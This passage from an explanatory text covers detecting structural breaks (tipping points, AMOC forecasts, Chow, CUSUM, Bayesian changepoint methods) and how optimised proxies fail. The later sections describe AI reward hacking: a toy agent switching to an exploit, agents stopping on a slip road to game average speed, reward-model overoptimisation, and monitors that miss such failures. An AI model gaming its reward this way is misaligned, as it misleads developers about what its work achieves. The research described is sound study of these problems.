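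In a study published in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea on a whole lake. Over three years they gradually added largemouth bass, a predator, to a Michigan lake dominated by smaller fish, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The signals that the theory predicts appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. This is good evidence that the signals can occur outside computer simulations. However, the researchers had chosen a lake they expected to tip and knew when to watch it, and they measured the lead time to the end of the transition, not its beginning.

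Looking through past collapses for warning signals can also mislead. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and picked out the runs that had collapsed by chance. Those runs often showed apparent warning signals, because a system that drifts a long way before it collapses looks more variable and more autocorrelated than usual. A fair test must therefore also count how often the signals appear without a collapse.

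### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The most prominent forecast of this kind is about the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), which carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south, helping keep western Europe mild. Fresh water entering the North Atlantic could make the AMOC collapse.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated that the circulation would collapse around 2057 if emissions continued as usual. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) gives the 95% range of their estimate as 2025 to 2095. Direct measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so they used about 150 years of sea-surface temperatures as a proxy. They assumed that the system was approaching a fold at a steady rate, and used the rise in variance and autocorrelation to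 calculate when it would get there. They say that a record of this length only marginally meets the conditions for early warning.

In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method to other temperature records and other proxies for the circulation, and the estimated dates ranged from 2050 to 8065. One problem is that early ocean temperatures came from few ships, and the variance of a regional average can change as coverage changes, even if the ocean behaves as before. The criticism leaves little reason to trust the date of 2057 or its 70-year range, though it does not show that the circulation is safe.

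van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023), in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, simulated a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) in a detailed climate model and found that the standard statistical warning signals depended on which interval before the collapse they analysed. They propose monitoring the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary, which reached a minimum before the simulated collapse. The 2024 study of collapse probabilities also found that salinity near that boundary was the most useful measurement in the same model. This approach uses a known mechanism as well as statistics, but most of its support comes from one model, which could have the wrong mechanism or threshold.

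The dispute continued in 2025. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point*, argue that the evidence from models and observations can be reconciled and indicates an approaching tipping point. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) considers the possibility that the circulation might collapse only partially. In that case, a correct warning of declining stability could still mislead people about how much would change.

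### Breaks that give no such warning

Critical slowing down happens because μ moves slowly towards zero and the stable state weakens on the way. Many sudden failures happen differently.

A single large shock can push a system out of a state that is not weakening. In such cases, the recovery rate, variance and autocorrelation do not change before the shock.

When a control variable moves quickly, there is too little time to collect data. If μ falls from 1 to 0 within 50 time units and an observer takes one measurement per unit, the whole approach to the fold produces only 50 measurements, too few to estimate the autocorrelation reliably at even one value of μ. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen list the time scales that matter: how long remains before the critical value, how fast the system approaches it, how long a record is needed to estimate the statistics, and how soon random fluctuations are likely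 to cause an early escape. The method works only if the record can be long enough to show a trend and still end well before the collapse.

Many thresholds, such as the charm threshold and the one in paracetamol poisoning, involve no loss of stability. Turbulence in a pipe is another example. Laminar flow is stable against small disturbances on both sides of the boundary, so a falling recovery rate would not locate it. Measuring an intermediate quantity, such as glutathione in paracetamol poisoning, sometimes helps where watching the outcome does not. AI researchers have looked for similar measures of progress inside neural networks.

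Variance and autocorrelation can also rise when no boundary is near. Variance rises if the disturbances become stronger, and autocorrelation rises if they last longer. Rising variance without rising autocorrelation suggests that the disturbances have changed. But even when both rise, the system may be recovering more slowly for reasons that never lead to a fold.

### Testing for a break at a known date

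When nobody has foreseen a break, the remaining task is to notice it quickly. The economist Gregory Chow published the classic test in 1960. An analyst fits the model once to all the data and then separately to the data before and after a suspected break. Two separate fits always have errors at least as small as a single one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. The test statistic is

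F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)],

where S is the sum of squared errors from the single fit, S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the separate fits, k is the number of coefficients and n is the number of observations.

Suppose the model is a straight line, so k = 2, and there are 20 observations on each side of the date. If S is 135 and S₁ + S₂ is 108, then F = (27/2)/(108/36) = 4.5. The usual 5% threshold is about 3.3, so the test rejects the idea that one line fits both periods.

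This threshold is correct only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. An analyst who tries every date in the middle 70% of the series and reports the largest F needs a threshold of about 5.9, so a value of 4.5 would not be significant. The reform of September 1971 is an obvious date to test for a break in British money demand. Stock and Watson had no such date for their 76 American series, so they used a test for a break at an unknown time.

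### CUSUM

The Chow test needs a reasonable amount of data from after the break. Monitoring data as they arrive is a different problem, because every observation requires a decision about whether to raise an alarm. The standard method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), comes from a 1954 paper on industrial inspection by the statistician E. S. Page.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes how the CUSUM algorithm detects a change. For each observation, CUSUM divides the probability density under the post-change distribution by the density under the pre-change distribution, then takes the logarithm. The result tends to be negative before the change and positive afterwards. CUSUM adds it to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

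For example, suppose a model's forecast errors have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the average might rise to 1. The logarithm is then the error minus 0.5. In the following invented series, the average rises after the fourth observation.

| Observation | Error | Error − 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
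| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 11 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 5.8 |

A threshold of about 5.1 gives one false alarm per 1,000 observations on average and raises the alarm at observation 11, the seventh after the change. The largest of these seven errors is only 2.1 standard deviations from zero. The Shewhart chart, an older method, tests each observation separately, so it would need a lower threshold to react to any of them, which would cause more false alarms.

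Lowering the CUSUM threshold also speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. Xie and colleagues simulate a rise of only 0.1 standard deviations, too small to see on a chart of the data. CUSUM raises the alarm 60 observations after the change with a threshold of 2, but with a threshold of 1 it would have raised a false alarm nearly 400 observations before the change.

### How long detection must take

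For a given rate of false alarms, there is a limit to how quickly any method can detect a change. Gary Lorden proved the main result in 1971, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024) traces how later statisticians extended it. Let γ be the average number of observations between false alarms, and let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. D is the average amount that one observation from after the change adds to the sum of logarithms. When γ is large, the shortest possible average delay, in the worst case, is approximately

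ln γ / D.

Keeping false alarms as rare as one in γ requires evidence of about ln γ, and each observation supplies D on average, so detection takes about (ln γ)/D observations. For a normal distribution whose mean shifts by d standard deviations, D = d²/2. If γ is 1,000, ln γ is about 6.9. A shift of one standard deviation then takes about 6.9/0.5 = 14 observations to detect, and a shift of three takes about 6.9/4.5 = 1.5. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer than this only doubles the delay, but halving the size of the shift quadruples it.

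These figures are approximations because the formula is exact only in the limit of very large γ. At γ = 1,000, a more accurate calculation for CUSUM gives an average delay of about 10 observations for a shift of one standard deviation. For very small shifts, the formula greatly overestimates the delay. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, it gives about 1,400 observations, while the more accurate calculation gives roughly 250. The 60 observations in the simulation by Xie and colleagues were still well below that average, by luck.

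Practical detectors can be much slower than the limit. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) studied how quickly a monitor can detect that a language model has begun to hallucinate, or write text that its source material does not support. The monitor uses 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of a word). Itkin estimated D at 3.5, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens the limit is ln 100/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens when they caught a hallucination, but every detector missed more than two-thirds of hallucinations. The average delay was 56 to 66 tokens when misses were included.

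Most of the gap between the theoretical and actual delays arose because the detectors' scores captured only a fraction of the information in the measurements. A version of CUSUM that assumed the measurements were independent and normally distributed took 41 tokens, far longer than the best detectors. Itkin's limit of 1.3 tokens relies on the same assumptions, so it may be too low. Still, the results show that a detector can be slow even when the theoretical delay is short. This matters for detecting reward hacking in AI development, because nobody knows exactly what a new form of it will look like.

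The delay is also longer when normal behaviour is only loosely defined. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) derives a limit for cases where the old distribution could be any member of a broad class. The new distribution must then be distinguishable from every member of that class, including the one it most resembles. The problem is worse if somebody causes the change and wants to hide it, because they can choose a small D, which by the formula makes the delay long. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies this situation.

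All these delays also hold only if outcomes arrive promptly. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, deaths accumulated over months, and monitoring only the heartbeats would have detected nothing.

### Bayesian change-point detection

CUSUM needs a description of the data after the change, which is often exactly what nobody has. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, replace it with a range of possibilities. Their algorithm keeps track of the run length, the number of observations since the last change, by assigning a probability to every possible value. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm does the following:

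1. For each run length, it calculates how likely the new observation was, using only the data from that run.
2. It multiplies the run length's probability by this likelihood and by the chance that the run continues, and increases the run length by one.
3. It also multiplies each probability by the likelihood and by the chance of a change, and assigns the total to a run length of zero.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and updates the estimates for each run.

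The forecast for the next observation is the average of the forecasts for all the run lengths, weighted by the probability of each run length. If a change looks likely, the forecast therefore relies less on old data, without anyone having to declare a break.

Suppose a long run of observations has established a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and there is a 1 in 250 chance of a change at each step. After a change, the new mean is drawn from a distribution centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 3. An observation of 2 raises the probability that a change has just occurred from 0.4% to only 0.8%, but an observation of 4 raises it to 63%. If changes were ten times rarer, an observation of 4 would raise it to only about 15%. The result can therefore depend heavily on the assumed frequency of changes, at least until more observations arrive.

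Adams and MacKay demonstrated the algorithm on measurements from a drilled well, stock market returns from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. In the well data, the estimated run length fell to zero at the abrupt changes in the average. These examples show that the method works on real data, but Adams and MacKay did not count false alarms or measure delays, so the results cannot be used to compare it with CUSUM.

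### Estimating the error in a new domain

Another approach is to look at how badly a model has failed when people applied it to new conditions in the past. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They fit a model to data from one set of conditions, which they call a domain, measure its error in another, and repeat this for every ordered pair of domains. The spread of these errors gives an interval for the error in a new domain.

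They applied the method to 44 groups of people who took part in experiments on risk. Participants stated what guaranteed sum they considered as good as a given lottery. The comparison included cumulative prospect theory, an economic model with four parameters, and a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. When they trained and tested the two models on the same group, prospect theory's errors were on average 1.06 times as large as the random forest's.

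The random forest looked better than prospect theory within a domain, but the ranking reversed when the methods were applied to a new group. Andrews and colleagues divided each error by the smallest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. The 81% interval for this ratio was 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest, so the random forest could do much worse outside its original domain.

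The difference seems to come from extrapolation. The methods transferred about equally well among 30 of the groups, each from a different country, in which participants saw nearly the same lotteries. The flexible methods did worse when the lotteries changed. Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree trained on one example, a lottery that pays $10 or nothing and that a participant valued at $3. The tree would also predict $3 for a lottery that pays either $20 or $10. An economic model can make the same prediction for the first lottery, but its structure relates a lottery's value to its prizes, so it would predict a higher value for the second.

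The guarantee for the interval depends on the number of domains, n. If analysts fit the model to r domains at a time and take the interval between the 1 − τ and τ quantiles of the errors, the interval contains the next error with probability at least 2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1. With n = 44, r = 1 and τ = 0.95, this is just over 81%. Few people have data from 44 domains. With only five, the guaranteed probability that the largest error seen so far exceeds the next one is only 4/6, or about 67%, and collecting more data within each domain doesn't raise it.

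The guarantee also assumes that the next domain comes from the same population as the earlier ones. Andrews and colleagues show what happens if that is only roughly true. If the new process could make any given sample up to Γ times more or less likely than the old process did, the n + 1 in the formula becomes n + Γ². In the example with 44 domains, the guarantee falls from 81% to 70% if Γ is 2, and to 18% if Γ is 5. If the next domain involves a mechanism that could not have operated in any of the earlier ones, no finite Γ is large enough, so there is no guarantee.

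A change of policy often creates this problem, because the data from before and after it come from different processes. Andrews and colleagues note that their method can still work if there are data from before and after many earlier changes. To forecast the error of the British money-demand equations after 1971, for instance, an economist would have needed a record of how similar equations had performed after comparable banking reforms. Data from ordinary years before the reform would not have been enough, however many years they covered.

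### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What its user needs to know or have | When it can give a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from theory | The size of the omitted effect, or a theory whose constants imply a cut-off | Before any test near the boundary |
| Critical slowing down | Evidence that a fold exists, frequent measurements, steady noise and a slow approach | During the approach |
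| Transfer-error interval | Errors from many earlier changes of domain that resemble the next one | Before the move to a new domain |
| Chow test | A suspected date and enough data on both sides of it | Well after the break |
| CUSUM | The distributions before and after the change, and an acceptable rate of false alarms | Soon after the break, if the change is large |
| Bayesian detection | The type of distribution, the range of possible new values and the likely frequency of changes | Soon after the break, if the change is large |

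These methods would have performed differently on the car from Haavelmo's example. If the tester had driven on 44 flat tracks, the transfer-error interval would have been narrow but useless on a 5% hill. Critical slowing down would have given no signal, because the car was not losing stability. CUSUM would have detected the failure only once the car was on the hill, at the first reading, where the error was about 25 times that of the stopwatch. Only a calculation of how gravity affects a car on a slope could have predicted the error before the car left the flat track, and the tester would have had to think of hills to make that calculation.

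## How proxies fail when they are optimised

When people or machines optimise a proxy, the search for a higher score itself moves the system towards any conditions that produce high scores, including those where the proxy no longer tracks the target. For example, a driver who wants a higher speedometer reading on a flooded road can get one by spinning the wheels, without the car going any faster. Driving up a hill is different, because drivers don't climb hills to improve a reading.

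### The four Goodhart effects

People usually call this kind of failure Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide it into four effects:

- Regressional: the proxy is the target plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest noise.
- Extremal: picking high scores leads into a region where the usual relation between proxy and target does not hold.
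- Causal: somebody intervenes in a way that changes the relation. A teacher who alters test scores raises them without teaching anything. Britain's 1971 banking reform, which upset the money-demand equations, arguably belongs here too.
- Adversarial: somebody with different aims exploits the proxy. In a well-known and possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

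Extremal failure can happen because the proxy oversimplifies the true relation, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. They write the proxy as M = G(s) + G′(s), where s is the state of the system, G is the target and G′ is an error that is small in the states observed so far. Suppose the true relation is G = M − 0.001M³ and nobody has seen a proxy value above 5. The target has never been more than 2.5% below the proxy, so treating the two as equal looks safe. Raising the proxy keeps raising the target until M is about 18 and G is about 12. Further increases lower the target, which reaches zero when M is about 32. The cubic term is an example of the added power term described earlier, and the change it causes is gradual unless the power is high.

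The other kind of extremal failure is a change in regime:

G = M + x, where M ≤ a

G = M + y, where M > a.

A proxy's relation to its target may hold exactly in every state anyone has observed, yet change outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the relation between height and wind speed, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Suppose the target equals the proxy score up to a score of 10, and equals the score minus 5 above that. Pushing the score just past 10 then cuts the target from 10 to about 5, and the score has to reach 15 before the target returns to 10. This is a mild case, because the target still rises with the score on both sides of the boundary. If the proxy had no relation to the target above 10, further optimisation would not recover the loss.

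A change in regime is the clearest way for a proxy to fail suddenly. Regressional failure is gradual. If the target G and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy brings Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(noise)) points of target on average. If the noise has a third of the target's variance, that is 0.75 points, however high the score goes. Causal failure often happens quickly in time, but it may be gradual in the size of the intervention. For example, if a teacher alters a tenth of the marks, the rest remain informative.

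Adversarial failure can be sudden because the adversary chooses between strategies. Breeding cobras is profitable only if the reward exceeds the cost of raising one. If most potential breeders have similar costs, a small increase in the reward could make breeding profitable for most of them at once, so that officials start paying for bred cobras instead of wild ones.

### Switching from honest work to an exploit

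An AI system that maximises a score can face the same choice. Suppose an agent of capability c can earn its score by honest work or by an exploit, which raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. AI researchers call this kind of exploitation reward hacking. Honest work scores 0.9(1 − e^−c), and its true value equals its score. The exploit scores 1/(1 + e^(−2(c−3))) and has no true value.

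Honest work improves quickly at first and then levels off just below 0.9. The exploit scores only 0.12 at c = 2 but improves rapidly after that. At c = 4 honest work scores 0.884 and the exploit 0.881, so an agent that always picks the higher-scoring route switches to the exploit at about c = 4.01. The agent's score doesn't jump, because both routes score the same there, but the true value of its work drops from about 0.88 to zero.

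The score's rate of increase jumps at the switch, from about 0.016 per unit of capability just before it to about 0.21 just after, so a score that had almost stopped improving starts to climb again. A developer could easily mistake this for progress. Someone who knew that honest work can never score more than 0.9 would realise something was wrong by c = 4.1, but developers often don't know the limit for their test.

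A tester can get an earlier warning by telling the agent to try the exploit. The exploit's score rises from 0.02 at c = 1 to 0.5 at c = 3, well before the agent has any reason to use it. Like measuring glutathione in paracetamol poisoning, this test works only if somebody knows what to measure.

Real agents don't choose so precisely. In a common model of noisy choice, the agent chooses the exploit with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(E − H)/T)), where E and H are the scores of the exploit and honest work, and T is the amount of noise. The last three columns below give the average true value for different amounts of noise.

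| Capability | Honest score | Exploit score | True value, no noise | True value, T = 0.01 | True value, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 4.0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

With T = 0.1, the true value starts falling well before c = 4 and never reaches zero, because the exploit's advantage is never more than about 0.1. A developer who checked the true value occasionally would have some warning of the decline. With T = 0.01, nearly all of the fall happens between c = 3.8 and c = 4.3.

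Averaging over many tasks also makes the fall gradual if the agent switches at different points on different tasks. If these points are spread evenly between c = 3 and c = 7, the average true value falls by about 0.2 for each unit of capability, even though the drop on each task is sudden. An exploit that works on every task, such as a way to alter the scoring program, would make the agent switch at about the same capability on all of them.

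### Sharp transitions in trained agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave an early demonstration of such switches in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these settings, each slightly different from the true reward, and trained neural networks of different sizes on them. Some proxies gave a goal too little weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity in only part of the system. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, depending on the setting.

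With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases the fall was a sharp transition.

The clearest example involves cars joining a motorway. The agent controls a car on the slip road, and its true reward depends on keeping the average journey short, but the proxy uses average speed instead. Agents with small networks join the motorway and slow the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stop on the slip road and never join, because this can raise the average speed. For example, if there are 20 cars and all of them travel at 22 metres per second while one merges, the average is 22. If one stops and the other 19 travel at 25, the average rises to 23.75, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

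In the COVID simulation, the proxy left out the political damage that restrictions cause. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it was politically damaging. Insulin dosing was the one case in which the true reward fell without a sharp transition. The proxy measured medical risk, while the true reward was based on the patient's expected cost. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin, but the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits.

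Whether a proxy fails can also depend on which aspect of capability increases. In the Atari game, bigger networks did not lower the true reward under either proxy. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell.

In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even in agents that exploited the proxy. A good correlation in ordinary behaviour is therefore not enough to show that a proxy is safe to optimise. The one exception was the motorway case with average speed as the proxy, where the correlation was negative. A simple check would have given a warning in this case, which is also the most vivid example.

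The evidence that these transitions are sharp is limited. Pan and colleagues marked them on plots of reward against network size and describe no statistical test for them. Networks of different sizes were also trained separately, so some of the variation between neighbouring points may be chance. The change in behaviour is stronger evidence than the shape of the plots, because a car either joins the motorway or doesn't.

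They built three simple detectors to test whether such failures could be caught without measuring the true reward. Each compared an agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked and trusted. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. One scored 89% on a traffic task but only 45% on the COVID task, where another scored 88%. Each task had only 10 to 23 agents, so these figures are rough. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but nobody could have known beforehand which one to trust.

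### Smooth decline against a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports a much more gradual failure in language models. The paper studies reward models, which are neural networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use a reward model's output as the reward when they train a chatbot. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and his colleagues used a large reward model instead. They treated its scores as the true ones and used it to label the training data for smaller reward models, which served as proxies.

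They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases, they measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution of answers from the original one. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true score R, relative to the starting model, was close to

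R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. They note that the second formula probably fails when d is very small.

In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gains disappear completely at d = α/β, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gains disappear at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Neither curve has a boundary, and the true score hardly changes near the peak.

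Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with n up to 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. However, this 60-fold increase in n raised d only from about 2.4 to 3.2, because d is the square root of the divergence, which is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The test would therefore not have revealed a boundary at d = 5.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the target score's rise and later fall mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation reaches cases where the proxy no longer tracks the target. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better because this holds in its training data, and then continue to reward length where it no longer helps. Regressional failure, in which optimisation also selects for noise in the proxy, would not produce a peak by itself if the noise were normally distributed, because a higher proxy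 score would still mean a higher target score on average.

Averaging is a likely reason for the difference from the traffic agents. Gao's scores average over many prompts, and the answers vary at random, so even if the language model switches strategy abruptly on some prompts, the average could still change smoothly. Another difference is that Pan's team varied the size of the agent, while Gao's team mainly varied the amount of optimisation. When Gao's team compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the true score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. Gao's team also used another reward model in place of people. It was of the same general type as the proxies, so it may have shared some of their faults.

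Gao and his colleagues did not expect the smooth curves to hold in all conditions. Their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the researchers warned that adversarial failure might break the trends abruptly. More recent models sometimes cheat on tests in ways their developers did not intend.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the work to methods that train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, and its typical error was about half that of a quadratic curve in the divergence. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so greater capability does not always make a proxy fail sooner. The study's measure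 of true quality was how often GPT-4 preferred an answer, which is also a proxy.

### Whether optimising a proxy must eventually do harm

These experiments cover only some proxies and amounts of optimisation. Several theorists have tried to prove that optimising almost any incomplete proxy must eventually damage the target.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a world with several attributes that people want more of, where limited resources force trade-offs. A proxy includes only some of these attributes. If optimising the proxy leads to a stable end state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum there, because otherwise the optimiser could still take resources from an omitted attribute and use them to raise the proxy score.

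Their example is a website that recommends content. Its true value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. No attribute can go below zero, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the proxy is revenue plus engagement. If those two attributes start at 1 and the others at 7, the proxy is 2 and the true value is 16. If the attributes in each pair stay equal and the squares still add up to 100, the true value is p + √(200 − p²), where p is the proxy. The true value rises to 20 at p = 10, returns to 16 at p = 14, and ends at 14.1 when p is also 14.1. Nearly a third of the fall comes in the last 1% or so of the proxy's rise. Someone measuring progress by the proxy would therefore think the end of the fall was sudden, even if resources had moved at a steady pace.

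Low values of the omitted attributes do not always make the true value very low, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition. For any level of true value, the set of feasible states at or above that level must be compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. They prove that this condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy can push the true value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

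In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. Neth's example has two valued features, x and y, neither of which can go below zero, and the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only x leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25. This is a loss for someone who starts with 3 of each, but a slight gain for someone who starts with 2 of each. The compactness condition is too weak because it holds in both cases, so it doesn't settle whether optimising the proxy does harm. It is too strong because it rules out any true value with a lower limit, and proxies can clearly fail in those cases too.

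Neth suggests a different condition, which he calls Actual Balance. Some feature that the proxy omits must be above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum must be worse than the present. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they were at the start. This condition is better because it can be checked against particular cases, but it also assumes most of the conclusion. People would disagree, for example, about whether a world with no diversity of content would be worse than the present whatever else improved.

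*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which optimising a proxy that covers everything people value can still lead to a catastrophic result. In one of its examples, the proxy's highest-ranked state is the one people rank lowest. As optimisation gets stronger, probability at first shifts between states in no simple pattern, then concentrates on that worst state.

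### When the proxy's error has extreme values

Another approach treats the proxy M as the target G plus a discrepancy ξ, and models optimisation as keeping only the options whose proxy score is above a threshold m. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of this selection on the target depends critically on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the target.

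If the target and the discrepancy are both normally distributed and the target varies more, the average target keeps growing as the minimum proxy score m rises, even though the correlation between proxy and target among the remaining options falls towards zero. For instance, suppose the target and the discrepancy are independent, with averages of zero and variances of 4 and 1. Options that score above 20 on the proxy then have an average target of about 16, although the correlation among them is only about 0.2. Optimising an imperfect proxy therefore does not always damage the target, and a falling correlation is not by itself a sign of harm.

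Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that the average target can fall towards zero as a power of m. In their example, the target follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the discrepancy has many more extreme values, which tend to occur when the target is low. The results below use constants for which the discrepancy exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x².

| Threshold for the score | Share of options that pass | Average true value |
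|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 13% | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2.3% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.14 |
| 15 | 0.4% | 0.007 |

Moderate selection nearly doubles the true value, but tightening selection from the top 13% of options to the top 1% removes more than nine-tenths of it. Nearly half of the options that pass a threshold of 4 have a high target value, but only about 1% of those that pass a threshold of 10 do, and the rest pass because of a large discrepancy. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, noise can therefore cause a fairly abrupt failure without any change in regime. Majka and El-Mhamdi say that researchers still need to find out how common distributions with such frequent extremes are in practice.

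### Limiting capability

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives the minimum number of bits of information a designer would have to provide to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent, when the objective depends only on outcomes and not on the actions that led to them. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer among those that an agent with an arbitrary objective would bring about. The second is 1 divided by the chance that a capable agent could achieve a given outcome, because the designer needs alternatives in case the first safe outcome is out of reach.

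The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the safety threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01, and the agent can reach any particular outcome with a chance of one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which a designer could easily provide. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger requirements, because describing a single outcome of a complex task might take terabytes. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but values must still be independent between groups. People's preferences have much more structure than that, which should make a safe objective easier to specify.

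They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation that does better than the starting point. Their model of limited optimisation rewards a high proxy score but penalises moving away from the original behaviour. With two options that start out equally likely, this is the same as the noisy choice in the strategy example, where the agent with T = 0.1 kept a true value of 0.26 at c = 5 and the exact maximiser kept nothing. The noisy agent did worse than the exact maximiser at c = 3.5, so limiting optimisation lowers the true value while the proxy still works. The theorem does not show how to find a good limit.

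None of these theorems determines how suddenly a proxy fails in general. Neth notes this limit in his own results, which concern only the end of the process. The speed of failure depends on the path the optimiser takes, and the theorems provide little information about that.

Neth suggests stopping optimisation when things start to get worse, which assumes that people can at least tell whether the true value is rising or falling. How well this works depends on how suddenly the true value falls. On Gao's best-of-n curve, stopping 10% beyond the best value of d loses only 1% of the gain. In the strategy example without noise, an agent whose capability is about 2% past the switching point has already lost all of its true value.

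## Whether sudden jumps in AI capability are real

The agent in the strategy example abandons honest work because its ability to exploit the scoring improves quickly over a narrow range of capability. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether real AI systems gain abilities this abruptly.

Researchers use words like "jump" and "phase transition" for changes along three axes. Some compare finished models of different sizes, some follow a single network during training, and some give a finished model harder and harder tasks. A jump along one axis is no evidence of a jump along another. For example, a network might learn a skill abruptly halfway through training, while a series of larger and larger finished networks improves smoothly.

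### Emergent abilities

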